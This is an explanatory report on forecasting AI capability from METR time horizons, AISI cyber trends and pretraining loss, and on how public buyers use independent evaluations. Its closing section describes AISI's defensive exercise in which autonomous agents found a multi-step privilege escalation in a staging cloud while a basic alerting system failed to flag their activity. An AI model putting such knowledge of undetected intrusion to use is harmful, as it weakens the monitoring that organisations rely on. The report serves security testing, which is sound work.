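After one year, the forecast task length is nearly seven 40-hour weeks at the faster rate and just over two at the slower rate. After two years, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than nine.

A forecaster who wants a date can turn the formula round. The time until the horizon reaches a threshold T is

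m = d × log₂(T/H₀).

The starting level could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If today's true horizon is about 12 hours instead of 27, each threshold arrives later by

3.6 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 4.3 months.

If the true horizon is 62 hours, every threshold, near or distant, arrives 4.3 months earlier. An error in the doubling time, however, matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. For example, the horizon reaches 54 hours in 3.6 months at the faster rate and 7 months at the slower one. It reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 and 43 months respectively.

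ErnestScribbler's corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10%, the one-year forecast would be between about 220 and 350 hours. This range accounts only for errors in timing people. It assumes that the trend will continue, and that difficulty for AI will increase with task length at the same rate even for tasks far longer than any in the suite.

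### AISI's changing cyber estimates

AISI's estimates show how quickly a measured trend can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9, so a planner's one-year forecast would have roughly doubled within three months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

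AISI fits its curve only to models that were the most capable at their release, so there are few points, and the newest ones strongly affect the estimated doubling time. Suppose five models came out four months apart and their horizons doubled exactly every eight months. If the last model's horizon had been twice as long, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons would give a doubling time of 5.7 months. If the last two models' horizons had both been twice as long, it would give 5 months. Doubling only the middle model's horizon would not change the estimate.

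Leaving out any one model changed AISI's pre-Mythos estimate only slightly, so the February figure probably didn't depend on a single release, though that check can't show what the next models will do.

AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. An isolated jump of one extra doubling would bring every later threshold forward by 4.7 months, and progress would then continue at the old rate. A faster trend would bring distant thresholds forward by much more. The two possibilities look alike until several more models have come out.

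AISI writes that its exponential curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular level of capability. Forecasters can still extend the curve, but they are then adding their own assumption that progress will continue at that rate.

### How past forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. Cotra put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

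Within two months, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far from the March guess. However, both forecasts were about tasks like those in the old suite, which METR had already described as nearly saturated in February, while the November figure comes from new, harder tasks. If Opus 4.6 also had a 12-hour horizon on the new tasks, the January forecast would have been nearly exact. If its horizon on them were only 6 hours, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to about 54 on the old ones, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile but still well short of 100. The best check would be to run the same older models on both suites and use the results to convert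 the forecast.

METR's staff also made forecasts, in an informal poll around the end of 2025. Ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the time horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, and twelve gave an average of 68% that it would pass 16 hours. They also saw only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable figure to report. The longest published horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, and one online commenter thought the staff's expectations were far above the trend.

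A result of 27 hours falls between the two thresholds, the range that the staff's probabilities suggested was most likely. It is ten times the result from a year earlier, 2 hours 42 minutes, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. The staff therefore did better than a forecaster who assumed a seven-month doubling time, though the change of tasks also complicates this comparison.

Other forecasters have been wrong in both directions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that it didn't. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5, which was released that month. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to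 1.3 times in 2026, well below the roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. Their follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. By July 2026, further data had raised this figure to about 75%.

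### What drives the AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also maintains a forecasting model. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of the model starts from the time horizon such a system would need, uses it to set the "effective compute" required (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), and estimates when a company will have that much.

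*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) changed two of the inputs. Kokotajlo reduced the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

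A constant doubling time would not produce that date. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so it was about 11 doublings short. At four months each, these would take until late 2029. To arrive sooner, the doublings have to get faster. The following simplified calculation starts with a four-month doubling in February 2026:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 11 doublings | Date reached |
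|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 months | Mid-2028 |
| The same | 44 months | Late 2029 |
| 10% longer | 74 months | Spring 2032 |

A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish a constant doubling time from one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling, but choosing one over the other moves the forecast date by more than a year. The project's own model is much more complicated, with 33 parameters according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One parameter controls whether successive doublings get easier or harder, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons in this way.

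In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. They added two other forecasting methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. They prefer the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder. For example, if uplift were 1.5 today, three doublings would take the remainder from 0.5 to 4 and the uplift to 5.

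METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues far more than any recent time horizon estimate had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that if METR was right, AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system and no human researchers would do better than a rival with the best human researchers and no AI. By November, every forecaster in the group expected it to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development.

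This forecast depends heavily on AI being the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that. nostalgebraist asks why the acceleration couldn't be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. If so, Anthropic might keep its new pace without getting faster. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Those models make a one-off jump less likely, but either AI or reinforcement learning could cause a lasting change of pace.

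The 2027 dates also require the acceleration to continue. Cotra has worked out how much AI must already be helping if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Some of that progress comes from using more computing power to train models, so algorithms would have to be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra's rough guess for today is higher, at 10 times, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

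On this calculation, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The existing speed-up rules out the strictest theories, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore thinks continued acceleration "could go either way", but expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even without it.

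### Whether capability has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to these trends. No measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer. Tests can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

Lewis illustrates this with METR's estimates for two Anthropic models. The 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, Anthropic would have added more in one update than the whole field had achieved up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd, and the measurements can't establish which scale is right.

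Lewis suspects that the exponential growth comes from how the time people need rises with a task's difficulty. A task that is slightly too hard for someone can take them many times longer, so steady improvement in a model could appear as exponential growth when task length is measured in human hours. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks drawn from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable.

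Lewis gives only a little weight to the argument that hours measure usefulness because employers pay for labour by the hour. As METR's horizon rose from about one hour to about five, the measured effect of AI on programmers in its studies went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. Nobody could have predicted the size of that improvement from the horizon.

Many forecasts don't need a scale with equal units. For example, a forecast of when a model will reach a time horizon of 100 hours on METR's tasks gives the same date whether the chart shows hours or their logarithms. The forecaster needs only a quantity that has changed predictably over time, and the logarithm of the time horizon has done so for several years, apart from some changes of pace.

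That reply works for forecasts about the test, but not for forecasts about a milestone such as the automated coder, because nobody knows where that milestone falls on the scale. Lewis's objection also applies to claims that AI is "accelerating", because a curve that bends upwards on one scale can be a straight line on another.

### Indices that combine many tests

The ECI tries to avoid dependence on any single test. Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, although most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks. It uses a version of item response theory that treats each benchmark as one question:

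score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the scores together, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided there is enough overlap.

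The size of an ECI unit is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and 150 on the current one. Lewis is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, just as developers released models that were good at reasoning. This could have exaggerated the acceleration in the ECI. METR's suite may have a similar problem at the point where its very short tasks give way to longer ones. If so, the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is weaker confirmation than it looks. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

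Epoch AI found no acceleration on one measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for the test's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Neither the ECI nor METR's similar index, the MCI, showed a new change of pace in 2026, even though a different kind of measurement did.

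### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its errors with the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct next token).

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Better predictions lower the loss. Unlike a benchmark, loss has no top score that strong models can all reach, and it doesn't depend on how an evaluator sets up an agent.

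In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same unseen text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on the method, according to a Swedish news report by Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The second line covers less than a year and therefore only a few models.

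If lower loss made models proportionally better at everything, the ECI and MCI should have sped up too. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a tentative explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer or check their work. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The ECI and MCI reflect both kinds of progress because they let models use output tokens flexibly.

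Suppose a company's models gained 15 index points in one year, with 12 from better use of tokens and 3 from better pretraining. The next year, they gained 5 from better use of tokens and 10 from better pretraining. The index would rise at the same rate in both years, even though pretraining progress had more than tripled.

This explanation requires one kind of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. METR published it as one of its less-reviewed research notes. Evaluators could test it by giving older and newer models the same very small output budget. If METR is right, a change of pace should be easier to see in those tests, because models would have less room to gain from extra tokens.

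The effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, support part of METR's explanation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. According to Techkoll, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed their loss. Conversely, a big improvement in loss can presumably take time to appear in finished models.

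Much of the improvement since the break in OpenAI's loss may be catching up rather than a new trend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a forecaster who extends the steeper line will expect too much. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because its loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their curves can't show which has the better model.

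Loss matters beyond forecasting, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to base shared limits partly on it. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would still allow large capability gains through reinforcement learning.

### Planning by governments

Governments often have to act before anyone can settle these questions. AISI says it tracks the pace of cyber progress to help governments prepare, and works with organisations such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose published advice to businesses has included guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

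If a government department needs 18 months to replace an insecure system, AISI's November 2025 doubling time implies that the cyber horizon will grow about fivefold in that time. Its February 2026 figure implies fourteenfold growth, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even that trend. These multiples don't measure how likely an attack on the department is, since AISI's tests did not cover well-defended systems.

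The department can still use the range to compare its options. Fixing known weaknesses and restricting access are worthwhile at either rate, and the faster rate is a reason to start earlier. In May, AISI similarly urged organisations to invest in basic security immediately. A measure that helps only if AI reaches a particular level by a particular month is much harder to justify from these trends. The department could instead decide in advance which result would trigger such a measure, such as a model completing a cyber range with active defenders, a test AISI has said it is developing.

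## Using the results in purchasing decisions

Independent tests could help a buyer choose among the models on sale now. Unlike a department planning for future attacks, a buyer can't wait for the next result. The rules that public buyers must follow are easy to find, but it is much harder to find out whether those buyers look at scores from AISI, METR or CAISI.

### What US federal buyers must do

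*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a policy from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to test sellers' AI systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must also let agencies keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the seller should not have access to it. An agency may leave the testing to the seller, but it must then, where practicable, ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify. These rules do not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

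OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in language models. Agencies that want to buy a language model must ask the seller for several documents, including the developer's model, system or data cards, which often contain the developer's own benchmark scores. Agencies have no equivalent duty to look for an outside evaluator's results, and neither memo mentions CAISI, AISI or METR.

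The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, introduced its own contract clause on AI in 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October and gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, and the contractor has seven days to report a material change that worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. Agencies still have to decide which tests to run.

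### CAISI's agreement with GSA

In March 2026, CAISI and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding, the closest documented link between an outside evaluator and federal purchasing. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the memorandum supports USAi, a platform where federal employees can use AI models. GSA has presented USAi as a way for agencies to explore models before deciding what to buy.

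GSA says that under the agreement, CAISI provides tools and advice on evaluating advanced models, choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and testing models in real federal work. The two agencies also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The agreement covers methods, and neither agency promised to give buyers CAISI's scores. CAISI has since stopped publishing its test reports.

GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued that agencies save months because GSA handles acquisition and testing. Central testing could avoid a lot of repeated work, especially on security. But GSA can't know how well a model will handle every agency's forms and requests, so each agency still needs its own test.

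CAISI's parent body, NIST, is doing other work that may eventually help buyers. It wrote its draft guidance on automated benchmarks partly to inform purchasing, and took comments on the draft until March 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

### Advice to British public buyers

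*AI Buyers Guidance*, from the UK government's central purchasing body, Crown Commercial Service, refers public buyers to the Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement*. Those guidelines date from 2020, three years before AISI existed. The government has since published a broader *AI Playbook*. *Procuring trust*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, draws on the playbook and recommends that buyers gather evidence about accuracy, bias and security, then run acceptance tests that reflect real use. An AISI result could be part of that evidence, but it couldn't replace the acceptance tests.

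In May 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the government had assessed requiring independent security assurance and red-team testing (simulated attacks) in public purchases of AI. The minister Ian Murray pointed to EN 304 223, a standard with baseline security requirements for organisations that develop or deploy AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a standard may help a buyer reject an insecure product but doesn't help much in choosing between two secure ones.

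### Informal use and other grounds for buying

Buyers can read the evaluators' reports voluntarily, but there is little direct evidence that they do, or that the reports change what they buy. Companies rarely explain in public why they chose one AI supplier over another. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that buyers may at first have seen AISI as reassurance, but points out that buyers remain responsible for how an AI service behaves once they deploy it.

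Comparisons between models may have little influence on a purchase. In October 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a plan to buy Claude services without an open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that HHS wanted to continue its existing use of Claude and argued that no other product could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, found this argument questionable because these are fairly general chatbot services. HHS could have tested its claim by giving several models a sample of its own work. It plans to hold a competition later.

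Purchases also depend on politics and national security. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. After the Trump administration banned Anthropic across government, the Food and Drug Administration began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini.

National preferences can narrow the choice too. OMB's policy is to buy American AI where the law allows, so CAISI's finding that a Chinese model is cheap may be of little use to a federal agency. In Britain, a March 2026 directive tells departments to prioritise UK suppliers, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The UK Government's *Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement* (2026) advises departments to use a national security exemption from the normal purchasing rules where they can justify it.

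### Why the results fit purchasing imperfectly

AISI, METR and CAISI mostly test for dangerous or autonomous abilities, so a local council that wants help answering letters about parking fines won't learn much from a model's score on hacking tests.

Readers can also interpret the same score differently depending on their needs. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The best models answered about 67% correctly. A materials company might want the model with the highest score, while a security official might worry about how much that model would help a novice make something dangerous. Scale also found that models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. A company that needs strict controls on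 what its staff can ask would probably care more about that finding than about the 67%.

Evaluators may have tested a different version from the one on sale. For example, a security firm that bought GPT-6.2 Astra because of AISI's results might find that the public version refuses work that AISI's version would do because its safeguards were off. Results for the public version can also be out of date if the developer has since updated the model. OMB notes that agencies often get models through intermediaries, which may also add their own instructions and filters or train the model further.

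Evaluators sometimes report the cost of a run at advertised prices, but a large customer may pay a very different price. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 a year before HHS gave it to its staff in December 2025. Capability tests also don't cover how often the service goes down or how quickly the seller fixes problems, so a buyer may reasonably choose a slightly weaker model from a company that offers better support.

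### A buyer's procedure

1. Describe the work and decide what counts as an acceptable result before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the standard to suit a model that the staff already like.
2. Use independent results to make a shortlist. A large gap on a relevant test is a good reason to leave a model out. A small gap isn't, and neither is a missing result.
3. Question the seller's claims. If a salesperson quotes a benchmark score, ask which checkpoint, scaffold and token budget produced it, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test.
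4. Match the version and settings. Run the trial on the product that the contract would provide, with the same safeguards and a token budget the buyer can afford in daily use.
5. Test the shortlisted models on the buyer's own tasks.
6. Compare the cost per accepted result, including staff time.
7. Retest when the model changes.

For the trial, a buyer can take a random sample of recent requests, as long as it has the right to share them with the sellers. Random selection keeps awkward requests that someone choosing by hand might leave out. Graders should not know which model produced each result. Epoch AI's test on its own employees' work is a useful precedent.

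The test has to include enough tasks to tell the models apart. If one model succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and another on 60, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 percentage points, and the same 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Buyers should keep their test tasks and rerun them on each new version of the model, so that they can find problems without relying on the seller to report them. GSA's clause requires notice only of material changes for the worse, and an update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at one customer's work. OMB requires contracts to bar sellers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, which should also help keep the test tasks out of the next version's training data.

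A retest is much more useful if the buyer can act on the result. OMB encourages agencies to require sellers to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also tells agencies to seek terms that make it easier to move their data to another supplier. Without such terms, a buyer may be unable to afford to switch even after finding that its model has become worse than a competing one. Tillipman thought HHS appeared to admit this kind of dependence in its notice.

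### Cost per accepted result

Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of a company's tasks and costs £4 an attempt, while model B succeeds on 60% and costs £2. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the model succeeds with probability p, then

cost per success = (a + c) / p.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £5.00 | £3.33 |
| £4 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| £10 | £17.50 | £20.00 |

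Model B is cheaper if a program can check the results for free. If an employee on £30 an hour needs 20 minutes to check each result, each check costs £10 and model A is cheaper, because the company pays to check failures as well as successes and B fails twice as often. The two models cost the same when each check costs £4.

If both models cost almost nothing to run, as Claude did for agencies that paid $1 a year, the formula becomes c/p. The model that succeeds more often is then always cheaper, as long as checking costs something and takes the same time for both.

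The formula assumes that the company retries each task until the model succeeds, with the same chance every time. In practice models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the company might try once and then give the task to an employee. If the employee's work on a failed task costs h, the average cost per task is

model A: 4 + c + 0.2h

model B: 2 + c + 0.4h.

The cost of checking is now the same for both models. Model A is cheaper whenever an employee's work on a failed task costs more than £10. If that work costs £30 and checking is free, the company pays £10 a task with model A and £14 with model B, even though B had the lower cost per success in the table.

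Staff will also miss some errors. In the earlier example where the company retries failed tasks and checking costs £10, suppose one failure in ten gets past the checker and costs the company £200. In 100 attempts, model A would cause two such errors and model B four, which raises the cost per correct result to £22.50 for A and £33.33 for B. The price of an attempt hardly matters for work where a mistake could cost thousands of pounds.

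These calculations use the same checking cost for both models, but one model's work may take much longer to check than the other's. During the trial, a buyer should measure how long each model's work takes to check.

### AISI's search for flaws in its own cloud

Checking can take a lot of work, as AISI found when it used several frontier models to look for security flaws in its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks testing a staging copy of the platform, which was separate from the live system and contained no real data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and would try to gain extra permissions, read other researchers' data or steal login credentials.

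AISI tried three methods:

- A commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- An autonomous agent, which AISI built in Inspect, tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.
- A security researcher worked with a coding agent, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws. But an experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already protected against some of the rest. Sorting the real flaws from the false alarms took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this method needed the most labour of the three, although a buyer who counted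 only the reports would have thought it the best.

The autonomous agent and the researcher working with an agent both found a serious flaw in how AISI separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's data and running work without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. Tokens cost under £150 for one model to find the attack and less than £1,000 for the whole project. AISI has fixed the flaw.

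The token costs leave out salaries. If two engineers had worked on the project full-time for the two weeks at £400 a day each, their time would have cost £8,000, at least eight times as much as the tokens. A model that used twice as many tokens but raised fewer false alarms could easily have been the better purchase.

AISI ran the exercise with several models to compare them. Every model found something worth fixing, and different models suited different methods. AISI did not publish the models' names or individual results, so other organisations can't use the study to choose between developers. They can still copy the method, and AISI thinks any recent model is likely to find something useful.

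The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, because the staging copy had the same defences as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An organisation choosing monitoring software could run the same kind of trial, using the same AI agent to test each product in turn.
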